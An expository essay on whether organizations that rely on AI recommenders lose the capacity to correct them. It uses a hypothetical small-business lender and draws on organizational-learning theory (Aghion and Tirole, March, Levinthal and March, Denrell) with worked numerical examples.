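# Whether delegating decisions to AI recommenders erodes organizations' capacity to correct them

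## The question, the argument and its terms

An AI recommender is a system that scores, ranks or proposes options for a decision that a person or body formally makes. Hospitals use such systems to order waiting lists, employers to shortlist job applicants, and banks to assess borrowers. Critics worry that decision-makers who keep the right to decide may lose the ability to use it. People who mostly follow a system's proposals get little practice at working cases out for themselves, and an organization staffed by such people may in time be unable to recognize a wrong proposal or come up with a better one. Much of this argument comes from research on organizations that is decades older than the technology.

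### A lender and its recommender

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 small-business loan applications a year. A recommender proposes approving or declining each one, and a loan officer signs off.

The lender is fictional, but the arrangement is fairly ordinary. ECB Banking Supervision (2025), the arm of the European Central Bank that oversees large euro-area banks, found in workshops with banks that their credit-scoring models support decisions by people, though banks sometimes automate decisions on small retail loans. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong rise in European banks' uses of AI, including credit scoring, between 2023 and 2024. American banks had automated little by 2022, according to figures in the *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024) from the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits. One bank in ten had a scoring system that could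 automate at least part of the assessment for some loans other than credit cards, and fewer than one in thirty let a system approve loans by itself. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes a later stage, in which banks use AI to score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

A recommender can do several jobs at once, and Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, lists four that make AI decision support attractive: triage, proposing options, summarizing and stress-testing. At the lender, triage would sort the 10,000 applications into those that need a close look and those that don't. The system could also propose a loan size, a term or a form of collateral that the officer would otherwise have to search for. It could summarize a folder of tax returns and bank statements in a page, and let the officer test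 what happens to repayment if the applicant's rent goes up. In addition to these four jobs, the lender's system ranks applicants by their estimated chance of default, and that ranking drives the proposal to approve or decline.

The lender would want all this because it saves officers' time. To use invented numbers, if a full review of a file takes three hours, 10,000 files take 30,000 hours, or a year's work for about 17 officers. If signing off on a recommendation takes ten minutes, one officer can handle the same files in a year, at forty a day. Reliance is the degree to which the lender's decisions follow the recommender without independent work on the case. An officer who agrees with the recommender after ten minutes is mostly relying on it in this sense, while one who agrees after working through the file is not.

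Reliance on AI advice is a matter of degree and can sometimes be measured. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each then saw one of two fixed AI recommendations, one aggressive and one conservative, and could revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios, and adding a short rationale to the advice had no detectable effect. Savers choosing once with imaginary money are in a very different position from an officer deciding the fortieth file of the day, so the 37% figure shouldn't be applied to that officer. But researchers could use the same method in that setting, varying the recommendation and measuring how much of the variation appears in the decisions.

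### Who decides when an officer signs

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior holds the right to decide, and a subordinate looks into a set of projects and suggests one. The superior can also study the projects, which takes time and effort, and then pick the best one, overruling the subordinate if necessary. Otherwise the superior approves the suggestion, because choosing without studying the projects would probably turn out worse.

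The better a subordinate's suggestions are, the less a superior gains from studying the projects. Let *B* be the value to the superior of the best project, *e* the chance that the subordinate has learned what the projects are worth, and *α* the share of *B* that the superior can expect from the project the subordinate likes best. A superior who studies nothing expects *eαB* and one who becomes fully informed gets *B*, so the gain from becoming informed is (1 − *eα*)*B*. This is half of *B* when *eα* is 0.5 and a twentieth when *eα* is 0.95. A superior with many subordinates also has less time for each of them. In this model, superiors rubber-stamp because suggestions are good and time is limited, not because they are lazy or fooled. This is a sensible response, although an overloaded superior ends up endorsing many inferior projects.

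Park applies the idea to AI, arguing that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still give final approval. The analogy is imperfect because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has interests of its own, while the problem with a loan recommender may simply be error. A recommender also doesn't hold authority in the way an official does. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) argues that organizational rules can give machine outputs authority while people remain responsible. At the lender, "real authority" means that the recommender's output determines who gets a loan.

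### What correcting a recommendation takes

A boatyard applies for a loan in February. Its latest bank statements show three months of losses, and the recommender recommends declining. If this is a mistake, the lender's capacity to correct it consists of four abilities. Its staff must be able to notice that the recommendation looks wrong for a sound business, and diagnose the fault, which is that the recommender treated three winter months as typical of the year. They must also be able to propose an alternative, such as a loan with repayments due in summer, and act by overriding the recommendation and making the loan.

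The knowledge involved is often specialized. The FDIC survey report notes that even hard numbers in a financial statement may be difficult to judge as good or bad without knowledge of the applicant's industry. One person need not have all four abilities. An officer may notice a problem, an analyst may diagnose it, and a credit committee may act on it.

Acting also extends beyond the one loan, because the same fault will affect every seasonal business that applies. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes a bank-loan scenario in which the loan officer or risk manager can override a recommendation when an applicant's circumstances are unusual, and can pause the system if they find systematic bias. Changing the system may be harder than pausing it. A lender that rents a commercial language model can rewrite its prompts and workflow, but, as Park stresses, it cannot undo the values the vendor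 trained into the model.

A wrong recommendation can stand for reasons that have nothing to do with lost ability, and the boatyard's application could fail in three ways:

- Inability: the officer studies the file and cannot tell that winter losses are normal for a boatyard.
- Unwillingness: the officer sees the mistake, but an override means writing a memo, the loan is small, and the lender pays bonuses for files closed. The officer lets the decline stand.
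- Lack of authority: the officer sees the mistake and wants to fix it, but the lender's rules forbid loans below a certain score.

These cases look identical from outside because the officer signs the same refusal in each. Aghion and Tirole draw a similar distinction between a superior who chooses not to intervene in minor matters and one who rubber-stamps. The remedies also differ. A new bonus scheme might cure unwillingness within a month, and a rule change could restore authority overnight, but neither would supply missing knowledge of boatyards. From here on, erosion means a decline in the capacity to correct recommendations that is caused by relying on them and persists after a given decision is over. An officer's unwillingness on one busy afternoon is not erosion, but it could lead to erosion if years of letting recommendations stand leave the officer out of practice.

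### Exploration and exploitation

The theory behind the argument comes largely from James March, a Stanford scholar of organizations. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) divides organizations' activities into two kinds that compete for the same resources. Exploitation is using and refining what the organization already knows how to do. Exploration is trying or investigating options whose results it does not yet know. The lender exploits when it lends to the kinds of firm it already scores well and refines its scoring. It would explore by making fifty loans to seasonal businesses it normally declines, to see how many repay.

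An organization needs both exploration and exploitation. If it only explores, it pays for experiments but never gets good enough at anything to profit from them, and if it only exploits, it can settle into a mediocre routine. March argued that exploration is at a disadvantage because its returns are less certain, come later, and often go to a different part of the organization from the one that took the risk. At the lender, a branch that makes fifty experimental loans carries the defaults on its own books. The results are known when the loans mature, and head office may get more use out of them than the branch does. Getting better at the existing routine also makes the alternatives look worse, which can lead to a competency trap. The organization then keeps an inferior routine because practice has made it work better, for now, than a superior one it has not learned.

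### The argument in six premises

Put together, the case that reliance on recommenders erodes the capacity to correct them runs as follows.

1. A recommender makes the organization better at its present routine.
2. Reliance on the recommender reduces trials of other options.
3. Fewer trials shrink the range of alternatives that people can think of and assess.
4. Disuse lowers the skill that people need to judge recommendations.
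5. Correction needs both those alternatives and that skill.
6. The loss is hard to reverse.

The conclusion is that human oversight becomes only a formality. The officers still sign the decisions, but they could not improve them by departing from the recommendation.

Premises 1 to 3 build on one another and lead to a shortage of alternatives. Premise 4 leads independently to a shortage of skill. Correction is supposed to need both alternatives and skill, so either shortage would be enough to impair it, and a critic who shows that recommenders encourage experiments would still have to answer premise 4. The argument also assumes that the recommender sometimes makes errors that matter. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use a version of Aghion and Tirole's model to show that an organization with a perfect AI would use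 it and give it the final say. That organization would have no errors to correct, even if it lost the capacity to correct them.

Each premise is a factual claim that could turn out false. The first would be doubtful if lenders that adopted recommenders made loans no better and no faster than before. It would also be doubtful if recommenders mainly led lenders into kinds of business they had never tried, because the gain would then not come from doing their present routine better.

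Evidence that lenders with more AI try more unfamiliar things would count against premise 2, and one study may provide it. *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the share of US banks using AI rose from 14% in 2017 to 43% in 2019, and that banks with greater AI use lent significantly more to distant borrowers, about whom they have less of the informal knowledge that comes from dealing with a firm in person. *Bank AI use was linked to a smaller share of small-business lending* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports San Francisco Fed research that is in some tension with this finding. In that research, heavier recruiting for AI skills went together with a smaller share of lending to small and mid-sized firms, though this is only an association. Neither result measures trials directly, because a bank that uses its old scoring rule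 to lend to more distant customers may not be testing a new way of lending.

One of the jobs on Park's list, proposing candidate actions, may count against premise 3. If the hard part of a decision is thinking of alternatives, a system that proposes them could leave people with more. The premise would be false if officers who had worked with a recommender for years could still name and assess as many workable loans for the boatyard as officers who had worked without one. Counting the alternatives on the screen wouldn't be enough to test this, because the officers must also be able to tell which ones are good.

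People in banking already talk about the loss of skill in premise 4. ECB Watch's *AI Principles* recounts a speech in which the ECB's Pedro Machado named skill erosion among five main risks from AI, meaning that staff come to trust recommendations so much that they lose the ability to challenge them. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about workers who miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. These are fears, and inattention alone might explain missed mistakes. In the model by Athey and colleagues, people put less effort into learning about a case as the AI gets better, and less again when the AI has the final say. But they choose their effort afresh each time, so it would return immediately if the AI disappeared, whereas premise 4 requires that some skill would still be missing. It would be evidence against premise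 4 if officers' unaided performance, meaning their results with the recommender switched off, held steady after years of use.

Premise 5 perhaps shouldn't be accepted too readily. A lender could stop using a recommender because defaults had doubled, without anyone understanding why. Complaints from rejected boatyards might expose a fault that officers had missed. A second AI system might check the first. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, argue that the volume of AI output already pushes reviewers at AI companies either to rubber-stamp it or to pass the review to more AI. If such routes together let the lender notice and diagnose faults, propose corrections and act on them well enough, the officers' own alternatives and skill matter less than the argument requires.

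Premise 6 depends on how long recovery takes and how much it costs. If the lender could rebuild its officers' judgment with a few weeks of practice on old files, or hire people who already had it, erosion would be a maintenance expense. The lender is trapped only if the people who could teach the skill have left, or if it learns that it needs the skill too late to get it back.

The conclusion also needs a standard for real oversight, since a signature alone doesn't show that any took place. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and has real power to override or escalate the recommendation. Legal duties of oversight depend on much the same distinction between substantive and nominal approval. But an approver can fall short of this standard without any erosion.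 Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes decisions in which each contributor does competent work but assumptions, doubts and dissent are lost as one summary feeds the next, until the person with authority to commit the organization no longer has the grounds for doing so. For example, an analyst at the lender might write that the boatyard's figures cover only the winter, and the one-page summary might leave that out. The officer who signs the refusal might then be unaware of this limitation, despite knowing a great deal about boatyards.

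## Competency traps

A recommender that makes an organization better at its present routine is often a good purchase. The case against it rests on the competency trap, in which practice with an inferior routine keeps an organization from learning a better one.

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, trace the trap to two kinds of learning that happen at once. An organization learns which routine to use while getting better at the one it has. Its results therefore reflect practice as well as the routine's potential. They review research on aircraft production from the 1930s and 1940s, which found that labor costs fell as more airframes were built. The cost of the *n*th airframe was roughly *C*ₙ = *C*₁*n*⁻ᵃ, where *C*₁ is the cost of the first. If *a* is 0.32, each doubling of *n* cuts the cost by about a fifth. A manager who compared the thousandth airframe of an old design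 with the first of a new one would learn very little about which design was better.

### Two routines and a recommender

Suppose the lender judges applicants on their latest bank statements. Call this routine A, and suppose it earns 9.5 a quarter (all figures are invented and in units of $100,000). Under routine B, officers would study a full year of cash flow and fit repayments to the seasons. B earns only 7 in its first quarter, because the officers are new to it, then 1 more each quarter as they learn, until it levels off at 13.

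Switching to B costs the lender money at first. After three quarters, the lender's total is 4.5 lower than if it had stayed with A. B's running total matches A's in quarter 6 and passes it in quarter 7.

The lender then buys a recommender trained on A's records, and A's earnings rise to 11 a quarter. B is still the better routine in the long run, but its total earnings now don't pass A's until quarter 11. If the lender switched to B, it would be 10 behind at the worst point.

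| Running total after quarter | A alone | A with recommender | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 11 | 7 |
| 3 | 28.5 | 33 | 24 |
| 6 | 57 | 66 | 57 |
| 7 | 66.5 | 77 | 70 |
| 8 | 76 | 88 | 83 |
| 10 | 95 | 110 | 109 |
| 11 | 104.5 | 121 | 122 |

Before the lender adopted the recommender, a manager whose bonus depends on the next two years would have chosen B, which earns 83 over that period, over A, which earned 76. With the recommender, A earns 88, so the same manager would choose A, even though B still earns more over five years (239 against 220). The recommender has deepened the competency trap, although the lender earns more with it than it did before.

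This result depends on B remaining the better routine. If the recommender had lifted A to 14, A would be better and there would be no trap. The result also depends on the tool helping only with A. If a more general system helped officers learn B twice as fast, so that B's earnings rose by 2 a quarter, B would tie with the improved A in quarter 6 and pass it in quarter 7, just as it did before the lender bought anything. This fits Levitt and March's view that fast learning within a new routine makes a trap less likely. They also thought an old routine was unlikely to last if the new one had much greater potential.

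### Three kinds of short-sightedness

The lender in this example knows B's whole future, but a real lender would know only that B earned 7 last quarter and A earned 11. *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) argues that learning from experience leads organizations to neglect the long run, the larger system and failures.

Their example of neglecting the long run is Ford, which became extremely efficient at making the Model T and then had to shut its factory for a long time to switch to the Model A. Learning in one part of an organization can also reduce the pressure to learn in another. If the lender's recommender gets a little better at reading bank statements every year, head office has less reason to ask whether bank statements are the right thing to read.

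The larger system suffers because one organization bears the cost of an experiment, while its discoveries spread to everyone. Each lender may do best to wait until a competitor has worked out how to lend to boatyards, but if they all wait, none of them will learn how to do it.

An organization that sticks to what it does well has few failures, so it pays them too little attention. It also promotes people with successful records, who tend to underestimate risk. A recommender could make this worse at the lender. The lender's accounts show defaults, but they don't show that a boatyard it wrongly turned away would have repaid its loan.

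Levinthal and March also describe a failure trap, in which an organization explores too much rather than too little. It drops each new idea before it has had time to work, then does the same with the next. A recommender would help a lender in this trap if it kept the lender on one routine long enough to get good at it.

### When staying put is rational

A lender that stays with A may not be making a mistake. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models an agent that gets more productive the longer it uses a technology, up to a ceiling, and loses some of its expertise whenever it switches to a better one. Such an agent can become so skilled that it never switches again. A less skilled agent has less expertise to lose, so it may keep switching and can eventually overtake the more skilled one.

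Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, reworked this model for firms that look ahead. They found that overtaking can still happen if firms discount the future heavily, but never happens if they are patient enough. Patient firms upgrade even when it costs them money in the current period, so in this model skill in the old technology traps only impatient firms.

The lender would have to discount the future heavily for A to be the better choice. Let *d* be the value today of a dollar due next quarter. Over an indefinite future, B is worth more than A if *d* + *d*² + … + *d*⁶ is greater than A's quarterly earnings minus 7. Before the recommender arrives, this holds as long as *d* is above about 0.75. Afterwards, *d* must be above about 0.89, which means a discount rate below 13% a quarter, or about 63% a year. Few lenders have a cost of capital near that. A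 lender that knew these numbers and cared about its future would switch to B with or without the recommender.

So the trap probably needs another cause, such as ignorance of what B could earn or managers who will have moved on before B pays off. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a manager whose time horizon is shorter than the organization's. The manager chooses the trap without being mistaken, and the organization is worse off later, when it needs to adapt. The trap can't be detected from short-run output, because in this model AI raises output with or without the trap. Staying with A can therefore be rational for the manager but bad for the lender.

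### What the recommender improves

Whether real recommenders resemble the one in the example depends partly on what "better" means. March suggested in 1991 that in many situations computer-based decision tools improve the reliability of results faster than they raise the average. Against one competitor, only the average matters. In a large field where only the best performer wins, an organization needs an unusually good result, so a tool that makes its results more reliable may lower its chances of finishing first as well as last. This is mostly an improvement for a lender, which has good reason to care more about avoiding last place.

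What goes into the system also matters. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes packages of a company's proven practices that guide AI agents in writing software. The packages are designed to exploit existing knowledge, and the paper warns that a company with a package for almost everything may fall into a competency trap. Where no package exists, the agents fall back on general reasoning, which leaves some room for exploration. *Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration* (2026) argues that early business AI mainly automated existing work and cut costs, but generative AI has shifted firms toward exploration by producing novel scenarios.

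These arguments are conceptual and don't measure what firms gained. They make premise 1 more plausible for a system that scores applicants based on the lender's past decisions than for one that drafts loan structures the lender hasn't tried. The second system could still improve the current routine, but it might also help with B.

### March's model of a shared code

The calculation above treats the lender as a single learner. March's 1991 paper includes a model of many people who learn from one another through an organizational code, the beliefs contained in an organization's rules and procedures. The lender's code would be its lending manual.

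1. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. One of them might be whether winter losses are a bad sign in a boatyard.
2. Each of 50 people starts with a random belief about every fact: 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The code starts with no opinion on anything.
3. In each period, wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, that person adopts the code's opinion with probability *p*₁.
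4. In the same period, the organization revises the code toward the majority view among people who are right about more facts than the code is. If those who disagree with the code on a fact outnumber those who agree by *k*, the chance of a revision is 1 − (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ. With *p*₂ at 0.5 and a majority of three, that is 87.5%.

Nobody in the model observes reality directly. People improve only by copying the code, and the code improves only by adopting the beliefs of better-informed people, some of which are false. Eventually everyone agrees with the code and learning stops, whether or not the shared beliefs are true.

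March found that organizations end up knowing less when people adopt the organization's code quickly. Quick adoption makes sense for any one person because the code is consistently closer to reality than the average person's beliefs. But the code can improve only by drawing on people who disagree with it, and people who adopt it quickly no longer disagree. The best results by far came when people adopted the code slowly and the organization revised it quickly.

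*A Computational Study Explaining Processes Underlying Phase Transition* (Chanda and McKelvey, 2018) reports 10,000 runs of the model with *p*₂ at 0.5. The table gives the share of facts that the code had right once learning stopped.

| Population | Average *p*₁ of 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone adopts the code at the same rate | 80% | 73% | 70% |
| Mix of fast (0.9) and slow (0.1) adopters | 82% | 79% | 73% |
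| Same mix, but with more false than true beliefs at the start | 17% | 22% | 35% |

In the first row, fast adoption costs the organization about three facts out of 30. That is a real loss but hardly a collapse.

Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, simplified the model enough to solve it with algebra. In the simplest case there is one fact, the organization's code is wrong about it, and only one person is right. In each period the code is corrected with probability *q*. If it isn't, the person adopts the code's error with probability *p*, and the truth is lost for good. If neither happens, the process repeats in the next period. The chance that the code is eventually corrected is therefore *q*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*). With *q* at 0.5, this is 91% when *p* is 0.1 and 53% when *p* is 0.9.

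At the lender, that person might be the only officer who knows that boatyards lose money every winter. The lender has to add this to the manual before the officer starts believing the manual. Jo points out that fast adoption only spreads the truth sooner when the code is right, but destroys the knowledge that could have fixed the code when it is wrong.

### Slow learners and newcomers

March found that, for any given average speed, a mix of fast and slow adopters does better than a uniform group. Jo's version helps explain why. Suppose two people know the truth and the code fails to learn it in a given period. If each gives in with probability 0.5, the chance that both give in is 25%. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the chance is 9%.

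Slow adopters contribute most of the new knowledge, but fast adopters get most of the benefit, at least until everyone's beliefs have converged. An officer who resists the manual may improve the lender's knowledge, but may also have a worse year than a colleague who follows it. March saw no obvious reason for anyone to choose to adopt slowly.

Staff turnover can also supply useful disagreement. In March's simulations, new recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but their knowledge overlapped less with the code. Moderate turnover improved the code when people adopted it quickly, but only made it worse when they adopted it slowly, because there was already enough disagreement.

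Turnover mattered more when reality could change. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing each period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to chance, because people who all agreed with the code could not update it. Replacing 10% of people each period kept accuracy moderate. Jo's exact solution for a one-member organization likewise shows that the best turnover rate rises as reality changes faster.

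March added that recruits help less if their beliefs already match the organization's code. A lender might get little of this benefit from hiring officers whose previous employers used the same recommender.

### When most beliefs are false

March reported that the general pattern did not depend on the number of facts or people, but it does depend on what people believe at the start. In the last row of the table, Chanda and McKelvey replaced 15% of everyone's beliefs with false ones, so that people began with about 43% false beliefs and 28% true ones. After its first revision, the code was wrong on 84% of the facts, so badly informed people still counted as better informed than the code, and their errors kept entering it. Fast adoption gave the better result in this case because it ended the process before the slow adopters had lost everything useful they knew.

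March's case for slow adoption therefore assumes that people start with roughly as many true beliefs as false ones. Experienced loan officers probably do at least that well. A lender whose whole staff wrongly distrusts seasonal businesses might not do that well on that subject, and would have little local knowledge about it to protect.

### A recommender as the code

Other researchers have since added machine learners to March's model, but a recommender already resembles the organizational code in the original. Every officer sees the same system's output with every file, whereas a manual may sit unread for months. If officers come to agree with the recommender's assessments of boatyards, the lender loses the disagreement it could have used to improve the system.

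But an officer can approve a refusal and still think that the boatyard is sound, whereas people in March's model give up their own beliefs. Officers can therefore rely heavily on a recommender while being slow, in March's sense, to adopt its assessments as their own beliefs. Their knowledge then stays available unless it fades from disuse.

The analogy is weaker in other respects too. March's code learns only from the people in the organization, whereas a recommender can learn something directly from outcomes if the lender retrains it on repayment records. The lender can also replace the system altogether. A vendor's model may also contain knowledge that the lender never had. If it draws on thousands of boatyards' accounts, it may handle winter losses correctly when no officer would, and quick adoption would then be a gain.

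Frequent retraining may not solve the problem. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who form beliefs partly from one another and partly from an AI system trained on everyone's current beliefs. If the system updates too quickly, almost no way of weighting the training data reliably improves people's eventual beliefs across different social networks and levels of reliance on AI. If it updates slowly enough, some weightings do.

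This seems to contradict March, whose best results came from a code that changed quickly. But March's code learns only from people whose views are more accurate than its own, while the AI system averages everyone's views in fixed proportions, including those of people repeating its earlier output. March also found that revising the code more slowly was better when people adopted it quickly. For the lender, retraining on officers' decisions will help only if the lender can tell which officers had good independent grounds for them. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that specialized systems, each trained on people with first-hand information about one topic, improved learning on every topic, so the lender might do better with a separate system for seasonal businesses.

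Levinthal and March argue that tightly connected organizations are relatively good at detecting errors across the whole system and relatively poor at diagnosing them. If one recommender serves all the lender's branches, its mistake about winter losses will appear everywhere at once, which might get head office's attention. But no branch will be doing things differently, so head office will have no comparison to help it find the cause.

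There is some evidence that people can share an AI tool without coming to think alike. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared code submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, as AI assistants spread. Submissions became more similar in their literal wording, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems had converged. This counts against assuming that a shared tool works like March's code. However, Kaggle contestants are trying to beat one another, so they have much more reason to look for a different approach than an officer with forty files to sign off by the end of the day.

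## How reliance crowds out exploration

Crowding out happens when the returns to exploitation reduce exploration, and it can lead to a competency trap. If the lender used to make fifty unusual loans a year and now makes ten, exploitation has crowded out most of its exploration. The lender is in a trap only if something it no longer tries would have turned out better than what it does now. Premise 2, that reliance on a recommender reduces trials of other options, concerns only crowding out, so it could be true even if none of the options the lender stopped trying were better.

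### Process management in photography and paint

Researchers looked for crowding out well before most organizations had AI recommenders. In *Process Management and Technological Innovation*, Benner and Tushman (2002) followed photography and paint companies from 1980 to 1999, when many companies adopted process management, in which staff document how they work, measure the results and remove variation. They measured each company's adoption by counting its certificates under ISO 9000, a standard that requires companies to follow their own documented procedures. They also checked how much each company's patents built on knowledge from its earlier patents.

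In both industries, companies with more process management produced more patents that built on what they already knew, and such patents made up a larger share of their output. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that in photography, more certificates were associated with a significant fall in the number of patents based entirely on knowledge new to the company. The effect was weaker in paint. Photography companies also shifted from patents that drew up to about 40% on familiar knowledge to patents that drew 80% or more on it.

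Benner's explanation is that companies concentrate on what they can measure, and progress toward a product that doesn't exist yet is hard to measure. A recommender could have a similar effect. The lender's accounts would show the hours saved and the defaults avoided, but not what the lender might have learned from fifty unusual loans.

The study found an association, but companies chose when to seek certificates, so a company that had already decided to concentrate on cheaper film might have both sought certificates and patented small improvements. The evidence for a trap is weaker still, since Benner and Tushman only raised the possibility that this kind of inertia slowed Kodak's and Polaroid's response to digital photography. Paint companies were mostly trying to cut costs and solvents, so they may have lost little by exploring less. *Exploitation, Exploration, and Process Management* (Benner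 and Tushman, 2003) argues that process management benefits organizations in stable conditions but is incompatible with anything more than incremental change.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and would never sit on a stove lid again, even a cold one. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes the organizational version, called the hot stove effect. An organization that repeats what worked and avoids what didn't will stop trying an option that gave poor results early, even if those results were bad luck. To outsiders, it may look averse to risk or resistant to change when it has only been learning from experience.

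Suppose the lender makes ten loans in each new line of business and drops the line if two or more default. It will drop a good line, in which only 5% of borrowers default, about 9% of the time. It will keep a bad line, in which 15% default, about 54% of the time. Keeping a bad line is the more common mistake, but the lender will discover it as it continues lending and sees more defaults. It won't discover that it dropped a good line, because it makes no more loans in that line.

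This can happen even if the lender doesn't give up on a line completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who merely try a disappointing option less often. Suppose the true default rate is 5% in every line, and the lender makes ten more loans in each line that started badly and 100 more in each of the others. Over both rounds, the lines that started badly will show an average default rate of about 13%, and the others just under 5%.

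A shared recommender could help or hurt here. If three branches each try ten loans in a good line, each has a 9% chance of dropping it through bad luck, but the chance that all three drop it is less than 0.1%. The branches that had better luck will keep lending, so the lender will keep learning. A recommender that pools all thirty loans and drops the line at the same 20% default rate would drop it through bad luck only about 0.3% of the time. That is much better than 9%, but when it happens, every branch stops lending in that line at once.

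### Loans that leave no record

A declined loan produces no repayment record, so if the recommender turns down too many applicants, the lender can find out only by making some of the loans it would otherwise refuse.

Suppose 500 of this year's applicants are seasonal businesses, and the recommender's model predicts that 85% of them would repay. The lender earns $2,500 on each repaid loan and loses $25,000 on each default, so it breaks even if about 91% repay. The recommender therefore proposes declining all 500. But the model is out of date, and 95% would now repay.

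If officers override the recommender in 2% of these cases, the lender makes ten loans. The expected number of defaults is 1.5 under the model's prediction and 0.5 under the true rate. A single default is almost equally likely under either rate (35% and 32%), so the lender would learn almost nothing from it. If the lender instead approves 100 of the 500 at random, about five will default, compared with the 15 the model predicts. If the model were correct, there would be five or fewer defaults less than 0.2% of the time.

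| | 10 loans | 100 loans at random |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults the model predicts | 1.5 | 15 |
| Defaults at the true rate | 0.5 | 5 |
| Lender concludes that the model is wrong if it sees | no defaults | eight or fewer |
| Chance of rejecting a correct model | 20% | 3% |
| Chance of catching this error | 60% | 94% |

The larger test costs about $162,500 if the model is right. If the model is wrong, the test earns $112,500, and lending to all 500 such applicants afterward would earn about $560,000 a year. The test is worth running if the lender thinks there is at least a 6% chance that the model is this far off. This calculation counts five years of lending after the test and ignores discounting and the small chance that the test misleads.

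The random choice matters because officers might otherwise pick the 100 applicants they liked best. If five of those defaulted, the model could still be right that 75 of the 500 would default, since the other 70 could be among the 400 the officers passed over. The lender would have learned that its officers have information the model lacks, which is valuable, but it would not know whether to lend to the other 400.

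Loan officers who reject boatyards on their own judgment also learn nothing from those refusals, so premise 2 needs the further claim that people would explore more without a recommender. They might do so by accident, because they disagree. If one officer in ten likes seasonal businesses, and those officers see a tenth of the applicants, the lender makes about 50 such loans a year without anyone planning an experiment. If reliance on a recommender cuts that to ten, it has crowded out exploration that nobody knew was happening. But if all the officers already shared a prejudice against boatyards, there was no such exploration to crowd out.

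### When copying is free

People may also explore less because they can easily get someone else's answer. In the *Harvard Business Review* article *Research: Using AI Can Stifle Innovation. But It Doesn't Have To.*, Liu, Denrell and colleagues (2026) argue that AI makes knowledge so easy to reuse that people explore less independently and settle on fewer approaches.

*The Need for Absorptive Capacity Alleviates the Free-Rider Problem in Knowledge Production* (Denrell, Luukkonen and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, sets out the theory in a mathematical model. Each person divides their time between learning first-hand and copying colleagues. Let *q* be the share of time a person spends on first-hand learning, *w* the value of spending all one's time on it, and *P* the value of spending all one's time copying. *P* rises in proportion to how much first-hand learning everyone else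 does. Each person's payoff is *wq* + (1 − *q*)*P*.

If *P* is greater than *w*, everyone prefers to copy, but then nobody produces anything worth copying. If *P* is less than *w*, everyone prefers to learn. The group settles where the two are equal, so everyone's payoff is *w*, the same as if copying were impossible. For example, if *w* is 1 and *P* is four times the average *q* of one's colleagues, people spend only a quarter of their time on first-hand learning, instead of all of it, and are no better off than they would be without free copying.

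In an extension of the model, people need some knowledge of their own before they can use anyone else's, a requirement called absorptive capacity. In the simplest version, the value of copying is multiplied by *q*, so the payoff becomes *wq* + (1 − *q*)*qP*. People in the same example now spend 68% of their time on first-hand learning and earn 1.27 each, more than they earned without this obstacle to copying. If the obstacle were absent and a manager could order people to spend 62.5% of their time on first-hand learning, they would earn still more, 1.56 each.

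In the magazine article *Why making AI too easy to use is a risk for business*, Liu recommends "strategic friction", such as asking staff for evidence of independent work before they use an AI's output. Liu's example is an analyst who must enter a hypothesis and a list of variables before the system offers a risk assessment. Liu adds that routine tasks benefit less from such hurdles and that too many would slow everything down.

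This advice goes somewhat beyond the model, which contains no AI. In the model, people copy what their colleagues have learned, so copying loses its value when colleagues stop learning. A recommender from an outside vendor may stay useful even if no officer at the lender learns anything. If its recommendations are worth more than *w* and officers need no knowledge to use them, all the officers will stop exploring and the lender will be better off than before. The loss of exploration will do no harm until the vendor's system goes wrong.

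An experiment in Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, comes closer to showing how people behave when they can copy. The researchers gave 733 mathematicians, programmers and scientists two weeks to improve an algorithm for a problem in computational biology, and randomly assigned them to groups that competed separately for prizes. In one group, participants could see and reuse one another's work in progress, while in another they could see one another's work only at the end.

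| | Work hidden until the end | Work visible throughout |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 245 | 244 |
| Share who submitted anything | 19% | 14% |
| Average hours worked, as reported | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Solutions submitted | 319 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 100 |

People who could copy worked less and tried fewer approaches, as premise 2 would suggest. But this crowding out showed no sign of a trap. Their best solution was far better, because they converged on promising approaches and improved them.

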